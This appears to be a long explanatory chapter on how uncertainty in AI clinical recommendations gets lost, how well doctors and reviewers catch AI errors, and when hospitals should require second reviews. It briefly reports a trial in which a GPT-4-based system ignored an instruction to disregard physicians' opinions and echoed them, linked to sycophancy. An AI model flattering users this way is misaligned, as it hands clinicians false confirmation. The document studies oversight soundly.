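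This test was deliberately harsh. The disease was much rarer among the Boston patients, and their records lacked 7 of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from the Indian data. But the sets showed little uncertainty. Three of the five models still gave a single answer for more than 90% of the Boston patients. The models treated the filled-in values like any other measurements, so the sets didn't reflect the doubt about those values.

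Less drastic changes can also break the guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports on prediction sets that came close to their 90% target in validation. After the Covid-19 pandemic changed the data, they contained the right answer between 12% and 100% of the time, depending on the task. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, show that changing a language model's settings can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same.

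The guarantee is also an average over all patients, so if four in five are under 75, a system could reach 90% by covering 95% of them and only 70% of the older ones. The guarantee also depends on what the hospital recorded as correct. If its doctors had been using CKD-EPI for this drug, the sets would reliably contain the wrong dose. Even sets that meet their target can be of little use. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that sets usually contained the true class of abnormality but often included unlikely ones too.

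### Where the doubt gets lost

Uncertainty can be lost as early as retrieval, because search results that include a creatinine result don't usually show that the search failed to find a newer one. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. The models answered 83% to 89% correctly when the folder held only the relevant documents, but 68% to 81% with the full folder. Sometimes a model used up its search allowance and had to answer anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it ended the search itself, but only 44% of the time when it ran out of searches. Both kinds of answer came in the same format, so a reader could not tell them apart without being told. An audit found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the automatic grader scored answers, so small differences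 between models mean little.

Summaries remove more of the signs of uncertainty. The woman's "creatinine 1.1 eight months ago" could become "creatinine 1.1" in one summary and "kidney function adequate" in the next. If one AI agent writes the summary and another acts on it, the second relies on the claim with no indication of how doubtful it was.

Models may also settle on an answer too early. Jiang and colleagues describe a test in which ten models rated how much a new finding should change the likelihood of a diagnosis. The models chose the most extreme changes too often and the neutral option too rarely. In another study, 21 models did best at naming the final diagnosis and worst at keeping several possibilities open early on. If a case summary leaves out diagnoses that were once plausible, the doctor can't tell from it that they were ever possibilities.

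An answer's wording is a poor guide to how much of the evidence's uncertainty it leaves out. On a chart-reading quiz, Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Long conversations can make this worse, because a model's confidence stays high even as the model loses track of what came earlier.

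The last loss occurs when a system turns an estimate into a decision. Under the label's rule, clearances of 51 and 90 both lead to "full dose". A doctor who sees only those words can't tell whether a patient is well above the limit or could fall below it at her next blood test. The remedy is to pass the value, its range, its date and a note of any missing facts from each step to the next, and to check that the final decision holds across the whole range.

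### Numbers, ranges or no answer

Even if uncertainty reaches the recommendation, readers may misjudge it, especially when it is expressed in words. In 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por found that many people who read sentences from climate reports took "very likely" to mean much less than the 90% or more it meant in the reports. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better.

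This favours numbers, which mean the same to everyone and which a hospital can check against results. But a precise figure looks more scientific than it is. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which numerical explanations gave both experts and non-experts a false sense of objectivity. A doctor who reads "87% confident" may not ask whether anyone has tested that number on patients over 75.

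Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people relied on an AI system more when it showed high confidence and less when it showed low confidence, as one would want, but their decisions were no more accurate overall. Relying on their own judgement when the system's confidence is low helps people only if they have information the system lacks, as the woman's doctor does about the vomiting.

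A numerical range shows uncertainty in the data directly, and people seem to tolerate it. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that adding a range to a statistic reduced readers' trust in it only slightly. But "36 to 44" is useful to the doctor only if it appears with the limit of 50, the name of the formula and the date of the test.

Others would have the system withhold its recommendation, set out the evidence for and against each dose, and leave the decision to the doctor. Fischer and colleagues describe a study in which this made physicians more confident in their decisions but did little to improve their diagnostic accuracy. Plain admissions of doubt have worked better. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from an AI search tool. When the tool used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and gave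 more correct answers.

A system can also decline to answer. This prevents a confident mistake, but it may delay the patient's treatment, and staff may start to ignore a system that declines too often. Refusals can have nothing to do with doubt. In ConfidenceBench, most refusals to recall a word from a book were about copyright.

Declining to make a recommendation is most useful when the system also asks for the information it lacks. Lin and colleagues describe methods for choosing the question whose answer would most reduce the relevant uncertainty. That question may not be about the least certain item. In the woman's case, a well-designed system would ask for a new creatinine test rather than her exact weight before recommending either dose.

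## Do reviewers find the errors?

A system can show the doctor that a blood test is eight months old, but the doctor still has to notice that this is too old. Most verification likewise ends with a person looking at reasons, a cited label, translated rules or the choice of a formula. US law also relies on this when it exempts software whose basis a professional can review. Even a track record depends on somebody recognising which earlier doses were wrong.

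A reviewer's detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer recognises as wrong. Researchers usually study it by planting errors in AI advice, so that they know which advice is wrong. Many then measure how often people reach the right answer, which can differ from the detection rate. A doctor may suspect that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the correct one, or may diagnose the patient correctly without reading the AI's suggestion.

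### Planted errors

Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o and the usual medical resources. Half the physicians got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

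*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the altered cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that got worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS instead, citing a test of her muscles' electrical activity that was not in the case notes given to the physicians.

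Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Accounts of the trial can seem to disagree because some quote the reasoning scores and others quote how often the top diagnosis was right.

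Those averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in reasoning scores on the flawed cases was about 23 points before adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians never saw the errors. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the gap is help that the other group didn't get. The trial can't show how either group would have done without advice.

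In an earlier experiment, from 2023, Jabbour and colleagues had 457 clinicians in 13 US states assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided level when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with the biased model as 61.7%. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used raised it only to 63.9%, a difference that could have been chance.

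The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger drop. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly after a right suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
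|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers had invented the product, and a real one that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably not stay in a clinic for long, so the figures are a poor guide to how many cancers radiologists miss in practice. The rows are still worth comparing. Experience helped a great deal, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time.

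Ashoo describes a study published in September 2026 that measured error detection more directly. Junior clinicians evaluated medical information from GPT-4o in simulated encounters and detected 15.8% of its hallucinations. Thirteen percent of the clinicians detected none, and detection was no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

That rate applies to junior clinicians reviewing one old model's errors. Experienced doctors might find more. An invented drug is also easier to spot than a slightly wrong dose. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which helps patients, but the remaining errors may be the hardest to see.

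### Why reviewers miss errors

One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which researchers first described in aviation. The registration of Qazi and colleagues' trial, which MedPath reproduces, lists conditions that can make this worse, including short appointments, tiredness and financial incentives that favour speed over thoroughness. It also mentions diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible because something else shares the task.

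Some of this deference is a sensible response to how long checking takes. Suppose a system gets one dose in 100 wrong and a proper check takes five minutes. A doctor who checks every dose will spend, on average, more than eight hours for each error found, even if the checks catch every error. Most of those hours will seem wasted at the time, and a busy doctor will be tempted to check less.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also cites research finding that people defer more when an answer is harder to corroborate. In the 78-year-old's case, a doctor can confirm the creatinine value in seconds, but to discover that the system used the wrong formula, the doctor has to look up which one the label specifies and redo the calculation. A doctor in a hurry is therefore most likely to confirm the creatinine value, which is correct, without checking the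 formula that determines the patient's dose.

Explanations can make reviewers less accurate, because a model explains its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. Teng, Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of explanation (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, 2026). Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. After misleading explanations, the students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones, so asking how sure they were would not have revealed their errors.

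The harm an explanation does seems to depend on what the reader already knows. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on diagnosing skin conditions with an AI model. They compared four ways of presenting the model's prediction: a confidence figure alone, similar images, heat maps of the important regions, and a plain-language explanation from a language model (as listed in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*).

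In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the plain-language explanation had the largest effects on lay people. It improved their accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Medical students, who had practised little, deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

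Xu suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while beginners treat it as part of the evidence. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu adds that the people who could gain most from AI are often the ones it is most likely to mislead. This is a problem for a hospital that wants to use AI where specialists are scarce, because those places also have the fewest people who can catch its mistakes.

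The physicians' steadiness conflicts with the results from Jabbour and Dratsch. The tasks, the errors and the form of the advice all differed, so it is hard to say which result is typical. Knowledge of the particular subject may matter more than general medical training. A dermatologist reviewing a drug dose, for example, is closer to a beginner than the job title suggests.

### Judging first

An obvious remedy is to have the doctor reach a conclusion before seeing the AI's. The doctor has then already looked at the evidence and has an answer to compare with the AI's. In support of this, Xu and colleagues found that people who saw the AI's recommendation first deferred to it more. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a plain-language explanation came first.

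Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the remedy under harder conditions in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but made its accuracy fall over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

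Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those who judged first scored 52% in that block, against 65% for the others. Their first answers had not become significantly less accurate during the experiment, so their accuracy fell because they gave up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones.

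Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Participants' confidence in themselves dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt their own ears when they disagreed with the system. That explanation is tentative, and more than a third of these "physicians" were final-year medical students, who had little experience to weigh against the system's reputation. Real systems also rarely decline from 90% to 0% in 40 cases.

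Judging first may have had a different drawback in a trial where the AI was usually right. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI gave its opinion first in one group, and the physician did in the other. The system could then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, a difference that could be due to chance. Before any AI help, they averaged 75%.

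The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. This doesn't show which order is safer, because the researchers planted no errors and the AI alone averaged 87%, so following it was usually a good idea. If the AI had usually been wrong, following it would have lowered the scores.

In the trial, the physicians' answers also influenced the AI's. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time if the AI had seen them first, and 3% of the time if it had not. The two lists of next steps fully overlapped in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the physician's answers when making its own assessment, but it did not always do so. They connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their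 users, which training can encourage when it rewards answers that people like.

A doctor who types "I think she can have the full dose, do you agree?" may therefore get back the same opinion, better worded. The agreement feels like confirmation but adds almost no independent evidence. Bihorac suggests that hospitals ask vendors to demonstrate an arrangement in which the doctor and the AI each record an opinion before seeing the other's. This would at least make their disagreements visible, but Schlicker and colleagues' experiment shows that people may still choose the wrong opinion when the two differ.

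### Quicker checks, warnings and training

If people defer to AI because checking its answers takes effort, making checking easier should help. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI that sometimes gave wrong answers. On harder mazes, people followed wrong answers less often when explanations made the answers quick to check. In a maze, people can see whether a highlighted path goes through a wall. The heat maps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment gave clinicians no such definite check, because a model's diagnosis can be wrong even when it is based on the right part of an X-ray.

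A useful explanation for the 78-year-old's case would only need to show the formula the system used beside the one the drug label specifies. A doctor who saw "CKD-EPI" next to "Cockcroft-Gault" could catch the error without knowing much about kidneys. But the display's designer has to know in advance which comparison matters, and that is easier for drug doses than for open-ended advice.

Other designs force people to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos made some participants decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. These participants relied on wrong suggestions less than people who simply received an explanation, but they liked the designs less. Hospital staff may therefore object to such a design. Schlicker and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit may not carry over to every medical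 task.

Warning physicians about particular answers produced a more promising result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians with AI training assess six written cases. The physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained deliberate errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating for each recommendation, based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw the recommendations alone, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

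The physicians got both kinds of information together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems the likelier cause, since a doctor can use it to decide which of six answers to spend the five minutes on. A general accuracy figure doesn't help with that choice, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that theirs did harm once the system had deteriorated. But the traffic light may be less reliable for a model's natural errors, which other models may find harder to spot than errors researchers insert by hand. If all three models make the same mistake about a drug, the light will be green, giving the doctor another reason not to check the answer.

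Qazi and colleagues' first trial doesn't show whether training reduces automation bias, because all 44 physicians had taken the AI course and there was no untrained group to compare them with. Ashoo's claim that the course made no difference therefore goes beyond the evidence. The trial does show that physicians can take 20 hours of training and still do worse with flawed advice, though they might have done even worse without the training.

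Training reviewers in the subject itself may be more useful than training them about AI, because a reviewer who can work out the answer has less need to trust anyone. Bihorac describes a preprint in which some fourth-year medical students in China had an AI that gave answers on request, some had one that only asked them to explain their reasoning, and others had no AI. A week after the researchers withdrew both tools, 24.6% of the students who had started with the questioning AI solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those in the group without AI. The analysis left out 107 of the 496 students and the test was a single case, so the result is only weak evidence about how to teach the skills reviewers need.

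### Reviewing AI-written code

Programmers have an advantage over doctors because they can run the code they review. Many also say they are more cautious when AI wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. About 65% said they initially trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

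Much of the difference concerns the author. A reviewer often knows whether a colleague has worked on that part of the program before and can ask what a strange line is for. It may be unclear whether anybody understands AI-written code. Of the respondents, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves would be sufficient evidence for an AI-written change, while 28.5% said the same for a human-written one. They relied less on how much of the code the tests covered, and some partly rewrote the logic to check it.

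These are self-reports, and an experiment is less reassuring. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes labelled as the work of a person or an AI. The label made no detectable difference. Developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was more complex, which fits the evidence from medicine that people defer more when checking is harder. Each developer judged a small revision rather than a whole pull request, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But reviewers who say they are suspicious of AI code may still miss bugs in it.

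Rahman and colleagues cite repository studies that found many pull requests from AI agents received no human review.

### What the experiments may get wrong

These experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of AI-assisted diagnosis have used fixed written cases. A doctor with a written case cannot examine the patient, ask another question or wait a day to see what happens. In a clinic, the doctor could have examined the woman with drooping eyelids. Several of the studies also relied on students or junior staff, whose work a senior colleague would normally check.

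One trial with real patients offers some support for this objection. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's assistance. A program trained to tell the two apart did little better than chance, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The physicians apparently did not just copy what the AI had written, but the similarity of the notes does not show whether they would have caught a serious mistake in it.

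Real work can also be harder than an experiment. Participants in a trial know their answers will be marked, and they don't have patients waiting. If three of six cases contain an error, they have plenty of chances to become suspicious, while a doctor who has seen 200 correct doses in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. According to an editorial on Jabbour and colleagues' study, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, time pressure would probably make automation bias worse. So we can't estimate how reviewers perform in a hospital simply by adjusting the experimental figures upwards.

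The better defence is that people with AI help often do well even though they miss some of its errors. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. The same editorial notes that automation bias may benefit patients when a model performs well. In the dermatology study, the AI's explanations produced a gain of 13 for lay people when the AI was right and a loss of 21 when it was wrong. If these are percentage points measured from the same baseline, they balance when the AI is right about 62% of the time. With a more accurate AI, lay people would gain on average from its explanations, even though they are easy to mislead.

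This is a good argument for giving people AI advice, but a weaker one for counting on them to catch the AI's mistakes. If a doctor mostly follows a system, the patient's safety depends mostly on how good the system is, and the doctor's approval adds little protection. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. A person and an AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. When the system was reliable, with 90% accuracy, their participants scored 81% and missed the first standard. Once it began to fail, they missed the second. The physicians studied by Everett and colleagues easily met the second standard but did not do better than the AI alone.

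Most of these experiments also use fairly visible errors, such as a wrong diagnosis or an invented test result. Ashoo notes that there is little direct evidence on whether physicians can spot a faulty conclusion when every citation behind it is accurate. The 78-year-old's full dose is such a conclusion, because the label and the blood test are genuine and only the formula connecting them is wrong.

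## When should a second review be required?

Reviewers miss many errors, so a second review is not always worth its cost. A hospital can compare what a review is likely to save with what it costs. Under the simplest rule, it should review a recommendation when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the reviewer's detection rate, L is the loss avoided by catching the error, and c is the cost of the review.

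Suppose 4% of a system's doses are wrong, each wrong dose leads to $5,000 of extra care, and a review takes $60 of a pharmacist's time. A pharmacist who detects half the errors saves an average of 0.04 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $100 per review, which is more than the review costs. A reviewer who detects 16%, about the rate for the junior clinicians who checked GPT-4o's medical information, saves $32, so the hospital loses an average of $28 per review. The break-even detection rate is 30%. Showing the label's formula beside the system's could make errors easier to spot, which could raise the detection rate enough to make a review worthwhile.

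The rule also explains why hospitals use triggers, conditions set in advance that make a second review compulsory. Suppose a trigger picks out 100 of every 1,000 doses, and those 100 contain half of the 40 errors:

| Group | Doses | Errors | Saved per review if d = 0.5 | Saved per review if d = 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 20 | $500 | $160 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 20 | $56 | $18 |

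At $60 a review, even the weaker reviewer is worth paying for in the flagged group, but neither reviewer is worth paying for in the unflagged group. If only the flagged group gets a second review, the 20 errors in the unflagged group reach patients.

### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers also reject some correct recommendations. If a pharmacist wrongly changes 3% of correct doses and each such change costs $2,000, the expected loss is about $58 per review. This reduces the $100 saving to about $42, which is less than the cost of the review.

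Waiting for a second review can also cause harm. A patient with sepsis may be harmed more by waiting an hour for a second opinion than by a small error in the first one. When treatment is urgent, it may be better to start at once and review the decision soon afterwards, provided the treatment can be stopped or changed.

Measuring losses in money can be unfair. A refused loan of $500 looks too small to justify a $60 review, but a poor applicant could lose their home because of the refusal. And if the hospital applies the 4% average to everyone, it will review too few cases from any group for whom the system does worse, such as patients over 75.

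Some people are legally entitled to a review whether or not the benefits justify the effort. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A loan applicant who invokes that right does not have to show that the bank's model is often wrong.

### Letting a system decline or defer

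A system with a reject option can pass a case to a person instead of answering. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so. If a wrong answer costs $5,000, a referral costs $60 and the person is always right, the system should refer any case with more than a 1.2% chance of error (60 ÷ 5,000). If the person catches only half the errors, the threshold rises to 2.4%. Both thresholds follow from the cost rule, with d = 1 in the first case and d = 0.5 in the second.

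A threshold that refers more cases to people leaves fewer errors among those the system handles alone, but it also creates more work. Yorke measured this with the parliamentary questions that GPT-4o sorted by topic, using a hypothetical rule that flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99. In the main setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of the answers. Accuracy was 83.6% on the rest, compared with 69.6% overall, which implies that only about 45% of the flagged answers were correct. The rule caught many of the weak answers, but about one in six of the answers it did not flag was still wrong.

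The same 0.99 threshold was almost useless in another setup, where the model reasoned step by step before answering. It flagged 0.9% of the answers, and accuracy on the rest was 68.7%, compared with 68.5% overall. Across eight setups, the share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Scores read from the wrong part of the text may explain some of this. A public body that copied the threshold from one setup to another could unintentionally lose nearly all its human review.

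Some systems can instead answer that the evidence is insufficient. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight language models, using computer logs from simulated cyberattacks. The models had to say whether each set of logs showed an attack being prepared, being carried out or having had an effect, or whether the logs were insufficient to tell. The four answers were equally common, so guessing would score about 25%. The best model scored 44.4%. With accuracy that low, a hospital or security team could not assume that a model with the option to decline would use it at the right times.

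A reject option depends only on how likely the system is to be wrong. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, also takes into account how well the person would do. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of being right about one patient and the doctor has a 60% chance. For a second patient, the system has a 90% chance and the doctor has a 97% chance. A confidence threshold of 80% would send the first patient to the doctor and leave the second to the system, so each case would go to whichever is less likely to be right. A system that learns to defer trains on past cases that include both the correct answer and what people decided, so it can estimate who is more likely to be right.

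This can work well on past data. In 2023 Dvijotham and colleagues tested a deferral system called CoDoC on UK mammograms. Compared with the usual reading by two people, it reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But the method needs records of how people decided similar cases, and those records become less useful when staff change. The method may also underestimate a doctor who knows something that no record contains, such as the 78-year-old's vomiting.

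### Which conditions should trigger a review

Each common trigger catches different errors, as the 78-year-old's case illustrates:

| Trigger | Would it send her case for review? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| High or irreversible stakes | Yes, if too much of the drug could do lasting harm | Sends many correct recommendations for review |
| Low confidence | Not if the system is confident in the full dose | Misses confident errors |
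| Disagreement | Only if another run or model chooses the reduced dose | Misses errors that the runs or models share |
| Unsupported claim | Yes, because the report cited for her clearance gives only creatinine | Misses bad conclusions from well-supported claims |
| Unresolved pivotal assumption | Yes, because her dose depends on a creatinine value from eight months ago | Works only if someone has identified the assumption |
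| Unusual input | Probably not, since her age, weight and creatinine are all common | Misses errors in ordinary-looking cases |
| Random sampling | Only by chance | Catches few errors directly |

Unlike most of the other triggers, the stakes trigger selects cases where an error would cause a large loss (L), rather than cases where an error is likely (high p). It suits irreversible decisions, such as removing an organ. A hospital that used only this trigger would spend most of its reviewers' time on correct recommendations.

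Random sampling is the only trigger in the table that can reveal errors that all the others miss, though it seems inefficient. If a hospital reviewed a random tenth of the 900 unflagged doses in the earlier example, the sample would contain about two errors. Over several months, the hospital could estimate how many errors get past its triggers and look for what those errors have in common. It could also plant a few known errors among the cases to measure what fraction its reviewers catch. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

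### A confident error in the kidney case

Even if the system is 95% confident that the 78-year-old should have the full dose, a simple program can detect that the blood test is older than the hospital's one-month limit and that the formula is not the one named on the label. Either mismatch should trigger a review, however confident the system is.

The cost rule supports this because the 4% average no longer describes her case. In the earlier simulation, which allowed for eight months of change in her creatinine, there was about an 84% chance that her clearance was 50 or below. At that probability, even a reviewer who detects only 16% of errors would save about $670 on average.

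A case that meets the formula trigger should go to a pharmacist. If a case meets the stale-test trigger, the patient should have a new blood test before anyone gives a second opinion.

A trigger can also specify what the reviewer should look for. Fischer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the logic of an explanation better when it was phrased as a question. "Does a clearance of 51 by CKD-EPI meet this label's limit?" directs the pharmacist to the weak point, while "Please review this dose" may only prompt a recheck of the creatinine value, which is correct.

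### Two reviewers who make the same mistake

Adding a second reviewer helps much less if both tend to miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance is

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8

With ρ at 0.5, 12% of errors get past both reviewers, three times as many as when the reviewers are independent. An independent second reviewer catches 80% of the errors the first one missed, but the correlated reviewer catches only 40%.

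How often two reviewers miss the same errors can decide whether a second review is worth paying for. Suppose 4% of doses are wrong and the first reviewer misses a fifth of those, leaving 0.8% of doses wrong. If each error costs $12,000, an independent second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors saves about $77 per review, more than the $60 the review costs. A second reviewer who tends to miss the same errors as the first, and so catches only 40% of the remaining ones, saves about $38, which doesn't cover the cost.

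Reviewers may tend to miss the same errors because some errors are hard for everyone to catch, because the reviewers trained in the same way, or because one has seen the other's conclusion. Working separately does not guarantee that their misses will be independent. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program without collaborating. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been independent.

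The same problem limits the use of a second AI model as a reviewer, because even different models share errors. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

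A hospital can measure the correlation between its two models' misses by planting errors. If each model misses 20 of 100 planted errors and both miss the same 12, the correlation is 0.5. The hospital can probably reduce the overlap by hiding the first model's answer from the second and giving the second the original record instead of the first one's summary. For the 78-year-old, a plain calculator that applies the label's formula would be a better second check than another chatbot, because it cannot use CKD-EPI instead.

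### Double checks of medication

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient gets them, but in 2020 Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces medication errors or harm.

A later study suggests why. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital, then compared what they saw with the patients' records. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36 (1%) were checked independently. For 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other, for example by saying the expected dose aloud. The rest had an incomplete check or none.

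Where the hospital required a double check, doses that got one were not significantly less likely to contain an error than doses that did not. Few of the checks were independent, so this result mainly concerns checks in which the second nurse already knew the first one's answer, and it does not show that independent checks fail. The average double check took 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours for every 1,000 doses, which is a lot of time to spend on a safeguard with no detectable benefit.

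Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the hospital did not require a double-check, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they checked. The nurses may have been good at choosing when a check was useful, or more careful when the check was their choice. But nobody assigned the checks at random, so careful nurses may have checked more often and made fewer errors anyway.

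Independent checks have done better in a simulation, though not well enough to rely on. In 2018 Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned emergency and intensive care nurses to check drugs alone or with a colleague, and planted two errors. All the pairs noticed that a vial contained the wrong drug, compared with 54% of nurses working alone. Only 33% of the pairs and 9% of nurses working alone noticed a dose wrongly calculated from the patient's weight. The dosing error is closer to the kidney case, because nobody can see it without redoing the calculation.

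### One radiologist or two

Breast screening offers stronger evidence about what should trigger a second review. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites an estimate that this finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading, or about one extra cancer for every 2,300 mammograms read a second time. Each reading takes 30 to 60 seconds, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, so each extra cancer found takes roughly 19 to 38 hours of a radiologist's time.

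The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could choose which mammograms needed the second reading. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. An early analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group shows how sharply the score separated them:

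| AI risk score | Mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 | One |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 | One |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 | Two |

The 7% of mammograms with the highest scores contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. The software failed to score another 306 mammograms. Under the protocol, these went to standard double reading, which is a sensible default because a missing score isn't evidence of low risk.

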